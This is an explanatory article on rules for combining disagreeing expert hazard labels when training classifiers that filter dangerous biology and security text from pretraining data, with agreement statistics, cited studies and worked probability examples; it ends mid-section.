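# Combining conflicting expert hazard labels to train document classifiers

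## The four rules and what they are meant to achieve

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, when it learns to predict the next word across hundreds of millions of documents. A small number of those documents contain material that could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a pathogen. Developers can delete them before training begins. No team could read that many documents, so developers train a classifier on a sample that experts have labelled. The classifier is a much smaller model that gives each document a score between 0 and 1.

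Experts often disagree about whether a document is hazardous. One virologist may see a dangerous protocol where two colleagues see routine laboratory practice, but the developer still needs a label to train the classifier. The developer has four main options: take a majority vote, ask people to settle the conflict, treat a single expert's flag as enough, or use a "soft" label that records the split. The choice can affect how much hazardous text the filter catches, how much harmless science it removes, and what a classifier score means.

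### Building a hazard filter

A hazard label is an expert's judgment about whether a document contains content that developers should keep out of training data. Each labelled document becomes a training example with a target score, and training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores are close to the targets. The developer then runs the trained classifier over the whole corpus, picks a threshold, and removes every document that scores above it.

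O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter of this type for a pretraining corpus of about 410 million documents. A classifier is slow compared with a word search, so they first searched for terms from a list of 6,178 technical expressions. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It read long documents in chunks, and if any chunk scored above a threshold of 0.0105, they removed the whole document. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic with a threshold of 0.939. Because the two classifiers were trained differently, the thresholds alone don't show which filter is stricter. Both teams removed whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level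 data filtering* (2026) instead filters single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, which also requires labels.

### One document under four rules

In an invented example, three experts read a virology methods paper that explains how a laboratory grows a virus and measures how much of it is present. One expert flags the paper as hazardous and two do not, so its vote share, the fraction of its experts who flagged it, is one third.

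Under a **majority vote**, a document counts as hazardous if more than half of its experts flag it. One in three falls short, so the paper enters training with a target of 0, exactly like a cake recipe. (With a panel of two, "more than half" means both.)

In **adjudication**, the three experts discuss their disagreement, or another expert, usually more senior, reads the paper and decides. The resulting target is 0 or 1, and the original votes alone do not determine which. This is the only one of the four rules that adds new information about the paper, but it takes extra expert time for every contested document.

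Under the **single-flag rule**, a document that only one expert flags gets a target of 1, the same as a document that all three flag.

All of these produce a hard label, a target that is either hazardous (1) or harmless (0). A **soft label** can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and usually equals the share of votes for hazardous, so the paper's target is 0.33.

| Rule | No flags | One flag of three | Two flags of three | Three flags |
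|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjudication | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Single-flag rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

A classifier can be trained towards a target of 0.33 even though the filter must eventually keep or delete the paper. The usual technique, described in the survey *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), is to use a penalty that accepts fractional targets, most commonly cross-entropy. For a target *t* and a score *s*, the penalty is −*t* ln *s* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *s*). When *t* is one third, the penalty is about 0.64 at a score of 0.33, 1.54 at 0.01 and 1.57 at 0.90, so training pulls the score towards the vote share. A soft label postpones the decision to keep or delete the paper, which a hard label fixes before training, until a threshold is applied to the score. With a score of 0.33, the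 paper stays in the corpus at a threshold of 0.5 and is removed at 0.2.

A developer could also leave contested documents out of the training sample. Uma and colleagues report that classifiers trained only on items with high agreement tended to be right when they flagged something, but missed a lot when applied to items of every kind. Requiring consensus works better for building a test, because test writers can drop a prompt they disagree on, while a filter has to score every document in the corpus, including those experts would disagree on. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 542 prompts to check which biology questions a model refuses, and included a prompt only after three rounds of expert review and consensus approval.

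### Counting the errors

To test a classifier, a developer needs a reference standard, meaning labels that everyone agrees to take as true for the purpose of the test. Suppose such labels exist for an invented corpus of 100,000 documents, and that the filter has done its work:

| | Truly hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Kept | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
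| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are hazardous, here 1%. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags, here 4,950 of 99,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, here 900 of 5,850, or about 15%. Collateral removal is the harmless science among the 4,950 wrongly flagged documents.

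Precision is low because few documents in the corpus are hazardous. If 10% were hazardous, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 67%. If 0.1% were, precision would be below 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise both recall and the false positive rate but can't reduce either, so neither figure means much without the other.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the documents it scores 0.3 are positive. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the documents into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's mean score and its observed frequency of positives, weighting each bin by its size. If 600 documents are in a bin with a gap of 0.05 and the other 400 are in a bin with a gap of 0.10, the ECE is 0.07.

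The meaning of "positive" depends on the rule. With majority labels from three experts, a calibrated score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that at least two of them would flag the document. With single-flag labels, it means a 30% chance that at least one would. With adjudicated labels, the score is the chance that adjudication would end in "hazardous", and with soft labels it is the expected share of experts who would flag the document. A reference standard built from expert labels also depends on which of these rules was used. A classifier trained on single-flag labels will therefore appear to flag too many documents when tested against a majority standard, even if it predicts single-flag labels perfectly.

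Raw agreement between labellers can be misleadingly high when the label is rare, so a separate measure is needed. Two experts who each flag 2% of documents at random will agree about 96% of the time, nearly always on documents that neither flagged. Kappa and alpha correct for this by scaling agreement so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Rarity and the cost of errors

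Most documents in a pretraining corpus have nothing to do with biology, and most of those about biology have nothing to do with weapons. Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of biomedical articles concerns such things as obtaining dangerous pathogens or getting around biosecurity measures. As a rough indication of scale, the filter built by O'Brien and colleagues removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or nearly 4 million, with its classifier's threshold at 0.5. That figure probably overstates the prevalence of dangerous material, because the filter targeted harmless dual-use biology as a proxy and must also have removed some false positives.

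Misses and false alarms affect different people. *DETER* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge, notes that the model can still learn from a missed document, while wrongly flagging a document removes potentially useful content. Its experiments did not vary classifier quality, so they do not show how many misses it takes to undo a filter. If a miss contributes to an attack, the victims may be people who never used the model. False alarms affect the model's legitimate users, especially researchers, students and clinicians. Chen and colleagues found that when their filter became too aggressive, the main loss was in chemistry and biology.

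No formula determines how many methods papers are worth deleting to catch one hazardous protocol. This trade-off probably matters most for contested documents, because a paper that divides a panel of virologists is likely to be real science and close to the line between safe and hazardous. Deleting it loses more than deleting a random web page, but if the lone expert who flagged it was right, keeping it also does more harm than keeping a random page.

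### Why experts disagree

Whether a rule makes sense depends on why the experts split. Four causes matter for hazard labels.

The simplest cause of disagreement is a **slip**, where an expert skims past a section, misreads a sentence or ticks the wrong box. In two large language-annotation projects that Uma and colleagues cite, such errors accounted for 15% and 25% of the disagreements. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four tasks. None of these figures comes from biosecurity, where labellers are better trained but the documents are much harder.

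Experts can also disagree because of **missing knowledge**. The expert who flagged the virology paper may be the only one of the three who has used the technique, and so knows that the paper supplies a step earlier publications left out. Or that expert may not have known that the method has been in textbooks for decades.

**Unclear instructions** can make experts with the same knowledge disagree. If the guidelines do not say whether widely published methods count as hazardous, each expert has to guess. Uma and colleagues describe an image-labelling task in which people chose between categories such as "street", "inside city" and "tall building". Majority labels matched the official ones 77% of the time. Merging the eight overlapping categories into three broad ones raised the match to 95% with the same labellers.

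Finally, experts may **tolerate different levels of risk**. All three may agree on what the paper says, who could use it and how likely that is, but still disagree about whether the science justifies the risk. Better instructions can impose a common tolerance, but then whoever writes them decides how much risk is acceptable.

Slips are largely random, so adding labellers averages them out. The other causes of disagreement are systematic in Xu and Jurgens's sense, meaning that the same people would split the same way if asked again.

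A majority vote corrects careless errors. It works if the experts are about equally good and err independently, so that two careful readers outvote one careless one. It works badly if few of the experts have the relevant knowledge, because it can then discard the best-informed opinion on the panel. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) warn of cases so complex that most raters get them wrong and the real experts are a minority. If the experts disagree because they tolerate different levels of risk, the majority label reflects the middle expert's tolerance, which may not be what the developer wants.

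Adjudication works well when experts disagree because some of them lack knowledge, since those who have it can tell the others. It also often exposes unclear instructions. It helps less when experts differ in their tolerance for risk. If a senior expert breaks the tie, that person's tolerance replaces the panel's, and discussion may not produce agreement. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study of Parkinson's disease in which raters disagreed in over half the cases, and structured group deliberation did not remove all of the disagreement.

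The single-flag rule makes sense if the developer believes that experts overlook hazards much more often than they imagine them, or wants the most cautious person on the panel to set the tolerance. The rule has no check for mistaken flags, so they go into the training data.

Soft labels work best when the split reflects the document itself, so that a different panel would split in the same way. This is true of splits caused by differences in tolerance, and to some extent of those caused by unclear instructions. But a label of 0.33 does not show why the experts split. A paper that a tired reader flagged by accident gets the same target as one that a specialist flagged for good reason. Three votes are also a very small sample. When one of three experts flags a paper, the share of all experts who would object to it could plausibly be 10% or 60%.

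### A short history of combining labels

For decades researchers mostly treated disagreement as noise around one true label. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a statistical model that estimates each labeller's error rates and uses them to infer the most likely true label. It was still the most widely used method of its kind when Uma and colleagues wrote their survey. Projects that could afford experts typically collected two or three labels per item and adjudicated the conflicts, while other projects used online crowds. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, still call training on the majority label alone common practice. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement is a signal, and Uma and colleagues tested that idea on six datasets. Training on soft labels alone beat training on the accepted "gold" labels when the dataset was substantial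 and many good labellers had judged each item. Otherwise, a mixture of gold and soft labels generally gave the best results on conventional measures such as accuracy. A hazard-labelling project with three expensive experts per document looks closer to the second case.

Perspectivism goes further, holding that some disagreement between labellers is legitimate and belongs in the data. Cabitza and colleagues (extended version posted in 2021) distinguish a weak form, which gathers several opinions and then reduces them to one label, from a strong form, which keeps them all through training or testing. Majority voting and adjudication can therefore both count as weak perspectivism, and soft labels are a simple version of the strong form. Their case draws on expert judgement as well as matters of taste. In a radiology study with 13 experts and 427 images, no radiologist agreed with the majority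 more than 89% of the time. Much of the later work, though, deals with hate speech and similar tasks, where *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as modelling the perspectives that shape people's opinions and world view. Hazard labels only partly fit that description. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) separates voting that tries to recover a fact from methods that preserve valid disagreement. A hazard label involves both, because it depends on the fact of whether a protocol would work and on how much risk people are willing to accept. Existing methods offer limited help in telling the two apart. Xu and Jurgens, who sorted more than 110 works, found that researchers had paid too little attention to disagreement caused by the documents or instructions, compared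 with disagreement caused by the labellers.

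## How far experts agree about hazardous research and text

A rule for combining labels matters only when experts disagree. It is hard to say how often they disagree about hazardous material, because few studies have asked several experts to judge the same items independently. The most direct evidence comes from people who review laboratory projects for dual use research of concern (DURC), the US policy term for legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to do serious harm.

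### Eighteen reviewers and four projects

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four real projects from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One team wanted insects to carry protective viruses to crops. Another expanded the set of amino acids that cells can build into proteins. A third modified a fungus that kills cockroaches, and a fourth engineered bacteria to make psilocybin, a psychedelic drug that researchers are studying as a treatment for mental illness.

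The participants worked alone. For each project they read a packet of four to eight pages and answered questions, adapted from US government guidance, about the possible harms and benefits. They then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight measures the team should take, ranging from extra training to stopping the project. Each project received 8 to 11 expert reviews and 27 to 30 student reviews.

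Expert ratings for two of the projects spanned four of the five points on the scale. Two experts picked at random agreed about 60% of the time on whether to recommend a given measure, which is close to chance. On average the experts recommended 2.43 of the eight measures, or about 30%, and two people who each picked 30% of the measures at random would agree 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Experts agreed more often about modifying or stopping a project (81%) than about milder measures (53%), mainly because few experts recommended either.

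The experts differed even more about the field as a whole. Given the government's definition, they estimated that anywhere from 3% to 100% of current synthetic biology research has DURC potential. Their average of 46% was close to the students' 48%, but their answers varied more. Expert ratings of the individual projects varied no less than student ratings. The study gives no sign that experienced reviewers agree more, though with so few experts it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

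Some of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of dual use. Experts rated the psilocybin project 1.8 on average, while students rated it 3.5. Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups differed on whether making an illegal drug counts as dual use, which a sentence in the instructions could have settled. Differences in knowledge and in tolerance for risk would be harder to remove.

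Experts may be wrong even when they agree. They gave the cockroach project an average rating of only 1.6, and none of them would have stopped it, but iGEM regards it as a near miss and added new rules the following year.

### What a small panel can miss

US policy set five as the minimum number of reviewers on an institution's DURC panel. Greene and colleagues used their data to estimate how often a panel of that size would have no dissenter. Two of the eight experts who reviewed the insect project would have stopped it. If a quarter of all qualified reviewers would do the same, the chance that none of five randomly chosen reviewers would is 0.75⁵, or 23.7%. One expert in eight would have stopped the psilocybin project, so the same calculation gives 0.875⁵, or 51.3%. The same project could therefore meet opposition at one institution and none at another purely because of who sat on the panel.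 Discussion might not help, since a group that starts out in agreement tends to become more certain.

The calculation assumes that the eight experts are representative of the profession, but eight is a very small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for two out of eight runs from 3% to 65%. The chance that a panel of five contains nobody who would stop the project is 85% at the low end of that interval and less than 1% at the high end. The 23.7% figure is therefore very uncertain, but a panel can still miss any minority view, and smaller panels are more likely to do so. With three experts, a common number in labelling projects, a view held by a quarter of the profession is missing 42% of the time (0.75³). This limits how cautious the single-flag rule can be, because it has an effect only if someone on the panel raises a flag.

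The study probably overstates how much reviewers disagree about ordinary research. Greene and colleagues used a pilot survey to choose projects that were worrying enough to deserve review and likely to get different assessments. The competition's rules had already excluded the most dangerous work. Unlike real panels, the reviewers could not talk to each other or question the project teams. However, the analysis reduced four possible answers about each measure to two, which may have hidden some disagreement. All 18 experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe.

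Another limitation is that these reviewers judged projects, not whether a language model should learn from a particular text. A risky project can produce a harmless paper. The focus on borderline cases is less of a problem for this purpose, because borderline documents are the ones a developer needs a rule for.

### Correcting for chance

Kappa is based on the same kind of comparison as the one between 60% and 58% above. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

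κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each labeller flagged items at their usual rate but picked them at random. For the measures that Greene's experts recommended, kappa is roughly (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.05.

An invented example shows why kappa falls when hazards are rare. Two experts are each right about 90% of hazardous documents and 90% of harmless ones, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of documents, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Here is how they would label three different samples of 1,000 documents:

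| Truly hazardous | Both flag | One flags | Neither flags | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 410 | 180 | 410 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 730 | 82% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 | 802 | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

In the bottom row, each expert flags 9 of the 10 hazardous documents and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, or 10.8% of the sample. By chance, both would flag the same document 1.2% of the time and both would pass it 79.6% of the time, for a total of about 81%. Almost none of their agreement is therefore beyond chance.

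The experts are equally skilled in all three rows, so a low kappa alone does not show that the labellers are poor. It still reflects a real problem, since fewer than half of the 18 documents that both experts flag in the bottom row are truly hazardous. Developers usually enrich their labelling samples with suspicious documents, which makes kappa higher than it would be for the same experts on the whole corpus.

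Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also treat scores of 1 and 4 as a larger disagreement than scores of 1 and 2. Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of disagreements, but only between two labellers. Fleiss' kappa extends unweighted kappa to larger groups. All three measures fall when one label dominates.

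In practice, too, reviewers can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers checked whether AI answers contained made-up information. They gave the same verdict on 74% of the answers that more than one of them reviewed, yet kappa was negative. *Mobile health interventions for African adults with hypertension*, a literature review, involved a task closer to hazard filtering, because its reviewers had to pick a few relevant papers out of many. They attributed their low first-pass kappa partly to the rarity of relevant papers and partly to broad selection criteria.

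### Agreement on AI-related text

Many projects that label dangerous text publish no agreement figure. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) surveyed 13 collections of malicious-code prompts and found that none reported how far human labellers agreed.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports how often three security experts, with more than five years' experience on average, agreed when scoring 430 descriptions of software vulnerabilities. The experts judged how close a minimal demonstration of each flaw would bring someone to a usable attack, using a four-point scale with written definitions and worked examples. Pairs of experts gave the same score 52.5% of the time and came within one point 86.8% of the time.

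Weighted kappa was 0.65 with disagreements penalised by the square of their distance, and 0.52 with a penalty proportional to distance. Alpha was 0.615. In their widely used scale, Landis and Koch call kappas between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", while Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67, so the same labels can be rated good or inadequate depending on the convention.

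A filter needs only a yes or a no. When Saebo and colleagues grouped the lower two scores together and the upper two together, pairs of experts agreed 82.4% of the time. Whenever three experts split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so a pairwise disagreement of 17.6% means that the panel split on about 26% of the items. For those items, the choice of rule for combining their verdicts would affect the training target.

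That raw agreement is almost the same as in the invented example, and the sample is closer to the top row of the table than the bottom one, since 63.5% of the items ended up on the risky side. Every item described a real vulnerability or a deliberately vulnerable training challenge, so the experts saw none of the irrelevant text that makes up much of a corpus. The labelling tool let them call up a language model's suggested score, which may have drawn some of them towards the same answer. The team settled conflicts by taking the majority score or, if there was none, the rounded average. In a tie, they rounded towards the most senior expert's score.

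*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) reports the highest agreement, a kappa of 0.932. Two annotators graded 250 AI answers to biomedical requests on a four-level scale, from a refusal to a complete procedure, and the kappa was calculated before they discussed any differences. The paper does not state their expertise. The sample was chosen to cover all four levels, as predicted by an automatic grader, which helped prevent the fall in kappa that comes with rare labels. Refusals are also easy to tell apart from detailed instructions, and they made up more than half of the 2,400 answers from which the sample was drawn.

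The annotators' task was relatively factual. They used a checklist to record whether the answer named specific materials, gave quantities or listed steps in order, and they didn't have to decide how much danger was acceptable. The automatic grader made its most consequential errors at the boundary between general scientific discussion and technically useful detail, a distinction that a filter for scientific papers would have to make constantly.

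Psychiatrists judging chatbot answers agreed far less. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists 360 answers to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute training session with a full rubric, the psychiatrists rated eight aspects of each answer from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight aspects, and alpha was below zero for four of them.

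In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and the third about whether it suited the person's culture. They agreed least on whether the chatbot had been clear about its own limits. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers and to 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4. This difference is systematic, and a mean score of 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's view.

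The correlations make the psychiatrists look further apart than they were. Their scores typically differed from the panel's average by about half a point, but most of the answers were fairly good, so there was little real variation to detect. Rare hazards lower kappa in a similar way. The paper also describes its two harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so those results need particular caution. The ratings of how clear the chatbot was about its limits do not have this problem, and are the strongest evidence that the psychiatrists were applying different standards.

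### Narrow questions, easy items and training

These studies differ in too many ways for their headline figures to show what produces agreement. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of whether narrow questions help, because the same people judged the same items in several ways. Three doctoral candidates in the relevant field scored each of 173 AI answers to dangerous scientific questions on how close it came to a workable procedure, how much it added to what the public could already find, and how harmful it was overall. Agreement (alpha) was 0.81 for workability and 0.77 for added information, but only 0.57 for overall harm.

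Li and colleagues attribute the gap to experts weighing risks differently. An answer can give complete instructions for something minor, or discuss something catastrophic without any usable detail, and to give an overall score, each expert has to decide privately which is worse. The wording probably contributed too, since each level of the narrow scales had a description, while the overall scale had only labels such as "moderate harm". Colleagues also reviewed every item twice, and it is unclear whether the agreement figures predate those reviews.

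Experts who appraised research papers on microbes and cancer also disagreed more on broader judgments. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), they disagreed completely on 7.7% of multiple-choice items and 19.8% of the broader ratings, most often when giving a cumulative score. Some of that difference may come from the number of answers available for each type of question.

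Narrow questions do not always produce agreement, however. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard for software flaws, breaks severity down into eight questions and combines the answers with a fixed formula. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 of its users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found inconsistent answers even for very common types of flaw. The problems had more to do with the questions than with the users' experience. Users had particular trouble judging whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. Nearly a third of them had never read the documentation.

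Jafari's psychiatrists also rated the severity and likelihood of harm on separate scales, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between them. Splitting up a judgment seems to help when labellers can check each part against the text and understand the question in the same way. Even then, somebody has to decide how much each part counts.

Nine months after the original survey, 59 of Wunder's participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Some disagreement between experts therefore arises because individual experts are inconsistent, and a single round of labelling is not enough to distinguish this inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion.

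The effect of easy items is harder to isolate. Greene and colleagues picked projects that were likely to divide reviewers and found agreement close to chance, whereas Zhu and colleagues covered the whole range from refusals to full procedures and found almost perfect agreement. Clear cases may have raised agreement in the second study, but the two studies also used different questions and kinds of labeller. A proper test would give one panel both obvious and borderline documents under the same instructions. Greene and colleagues recommend a similar approach that uses clearly low-risk and high-risk projects as benchmarks.

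Some evidence suggests that shared training improves agreement. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators sorted three batches of 50 documents into categories. After each batch, they discussed their differences and revised the guidelines. Kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88. Because each batch was new, the annotators had probably learned something that applied beyond the documents they had discussed, unless the last batch happened to be easier. After that, only one person labelled each document, so the dataset doesn't record any remaining disagreement.

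In *ReasoningShield* (2025), three experts labelled 50 samples of AI reasoning as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, then discussed their differences until kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.80. This is weaker evidence of agreement, because a group that keeps talking until it reaches a target will end up reporting at least that figure. The psychiatrists' 90-minute session did not produce a shared standard.

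Careful labelling also takes a lot of time. Li and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 1.47 hours on each item, much of it checking facts, while Wunder's participants reported spending about five minutes on a typical vulnerability. At 1.47 hours per label, three expert labels for each of the roughly 198,000 documents in O'Brien and colleagues' training sample would take about 870,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. A hazard label should not need that much checking, but a developer who wants both a large training sample and careful expert judgment will have to compromise.

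### Biologists and security specialists

A developer who wants one filter for both biological and computer-security hazards might pool labels from specialists in both fields. No published study seems to have had both groups judge the same texts for hazard.

The nearest comparison is in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), where a biomedical expert and a computer scientist marked which passages in 200 research abstracts gave background, methods or findings, and agreed with a kappa of 0.788. Both were co-authors, and the biomedical expert had helped to create the labelling scheme. Their agreement suggests that an outsider can apply clear definitions to an unfamiliar field, but not that an outsider would recognise which details make a protocol dangerous.

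*BioDisclose* reports a kappa of 0.93 for biology and *CyberDualEval* reports 0.65 for security, but these figures come from different questions, samples and labellers, so the difference does not show that biological hazards are easier to agree on. If biologists flag papers more readily than security specialists, or the reverse, a classifier trained on their pooled labels will learn a different standard for each subject. A single threshold would then remove borderline papers in one field and keep equally risky ones in the other.

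## How each rule changes the errors in the labels

The rules produce different labels from the same votes, so the choice of rule changes which errors the classifier learns from. If the experts' error rates are known and their errors are independent, we can calculate each rule's error rates using basic probability.

The running example in this section is an invented panel of three experts who make mistakes independently of one another. Each has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and prevalence is 1%. These rates are guesses, because agreement studies measure how often experts agree, not how often they are right. However, the rates do not imply unusually high agreement, since two such experts would agree on 90% of documents with a kappa of only about 0.10.

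The calculations also assume that every document has a true label, so they leave aside disagreements about how much risk to tolerate.

### Counting flags

The majority vote and the single-flag rule both label a document hazardous if at least *k* of *n* experts flag it. With three experts, *k* is 2 for a majority and 1 for a single flag. Setting *k* to 3 gives a stricter rule, unanimity. If each expert flags a document with probability *p*, then

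P(at least *k* flags) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* experts from *n*. Using an expert's recall for *p* gives the recall of the rule, and using the false positive rate gives the rule's false positive rate. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same formula to study how organisations approve projects.

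For a majority of three, exactly two experts can flag a hazardous document in three ways, each with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2. That gives 0.384. All three flag it with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so the majority's recall is 0.896. The same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.8 gives a false positive rate of 0.00725. In a sample of 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, the rules would on average produce these labels:

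| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 80.0% | 5.0% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Single flag of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 992 | 14,120 | 7% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | 896 | 718 | 56% |
| Unanimity of three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 512 | 12 | 98% |

The majority vote misses fewer hazardous documents and raises fewer false alarms than a single expert. The single-flag rule misses only 8 hazardous documents, but it includes every expert's false alarms, so 93% of its hazardous labels are wrong. The unanimity rule has the opposite problem and misses almost half of the hazardous documents.

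Soft labels still attach some hazard to harmless documents, though not as yes-or-no errors. The vote shares add up to 4,950 for the harmless documents and 800 for the hazardous ones, the same totals as for one expert working alone. With soft labels, however, most of the false hazard comes from targets of one third.

### Sending splits to another expert

Suppose two of these experts read every document, and a more senior expert with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% decides whenever they disagree. For a hazardous document, both readers flag it with probability 0.64 and disagree with probability 0.32, so recall is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.95, or 94.4%. For a harmless document, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of 0.0025 + 0.095 × 0.01, or about 0.35%. Precision is 73%. This rule has higher recall, a lower false positive rate and higher precision than the majority vote, and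 the senior expert has to read only about 10% of the documents.

The improvement comes entirely from the senior expert's skill. If the senior expert were no better than the other two readers, the labels would have the same error rates as a majority vote of all three, because a third vote matters only when the first two conflict. Calling in the third reader only for those conflicts would still reduce the work from 3 readings per document to about 2.1. Sah and Stiglitz similarly point out that two procedures in an organisation can accept the same projects at very different costs. A single-flag panel can also stop as soon as someone flags the document, but when nearly all documents are harmless, it would still need about 2.8 readings per document.

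Adjudication cannot correct mistakes on which the first two readers agree. Both readers miss the same 4% of hazardous documents, so recall could not exceed 96% even if the senior expert made no mistakes. Of the 56 hazardous documents that this procedure misses, 40 never reach the senior expert.

The adjudicator may also be less skilled than assumed, because contested documents are probably harder than average. Only about 3% of the documents sent on are hazardous, so a small increase in the adjudicator's false positive rate would matter. If that rate were 10% on contested documents, the procedure's overall false positive rate would be 1.2%, higher than the majority's. Measuring how well real adjudicators perform requires studies that compare them with voting.

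### What a lone flag is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a document is hazardous after experts have voted on it. At 1% prevalence, the odds before any votes are 1 to 99, and each vote multiplies them by a factor. A flag is 16 times as likely for a hazardous document as for a harmless one (0.80 / 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 16. A pass is 4.75 times as likely for a harmless document as for a hazardous one (0.95 / 0.20), so it divides the odds by 4.75.

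One flag and two passes multiply the odds that a document is hazardous by 16 / 4.75², or about 0.71. This lowers the probability from 1%, the figure for a document nobody has read, to about 0.7%.

| Flags | Hazardous documents | Harmless documents | Probability of hazard | Harmless documents per hazardous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 84,880 | 0.01% | 10,600 |
| 1 | 96 | 13,402 | 0.7% | 140 |
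| 2 | 384 | 705 | 35% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 512 | 12 | 98% | 0.02 |

The last column shows the trade-off in relaxing a rule. Moving from a majority vote to the single-flag rule catches 96 more hazardous documents but mislabels 13,402 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 140 times as bad as a false alarm. Moving from unanimity to a majority vote is worthwhile once a miss is 1.8 times as bad. The majority vote is therefore the best of the three rules when a miss is between about 1.8 and 140 times as bad as a false alarm. Sah and Stiglitz proved that the net benefit has a single peak as the required number of flags rises, so a developer who finds a rule better than both the next stricter and the next looser one can stop looking.

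Treating a missed hazard as 140 times as bad as a false alarm may be reasonable if a missed document could contribute to a pandemic and a false alarm loses one methods paper. But this threshold depends on how often experts overlook hazards. If their recall were 60% instead of 80%, an expert's decision not to flag a document would be weaker evidence that it was safe. A document with only one flag would then have a 2.1% chance of being hazardous, and the single-flag rule would be worthwhile if a miss were at least about 47 times as bad as a false alarm.

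The ratio of wrong to right lone flags also depends on prevalence. In a labelling sample enriched to 10% hazardous documents, it falls to about 13. That number can mislead a developer, because the filter will run on the whole corpus, where a lone flag would be wrong 140 times for each time it was right.

The table also shows that documents with a soft label of 0.33 have a 0.7% chance of being hazardous, and those with a soft label of 0.67 have a 35% chance. Vote shares are therefore not probabilities of hazard, and using them as soft labels affects the calibration of any classifier trained on them.

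### When a majority vote is the best rule

In this example, a two-to-one majority is still more likely to be wrong than right, so the developer should require unanimity if all errors are equally serious. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the majority vote with the best possible rule, which uses the prevalence and the experts' true error rates, and works out when the two give the same label to every document.

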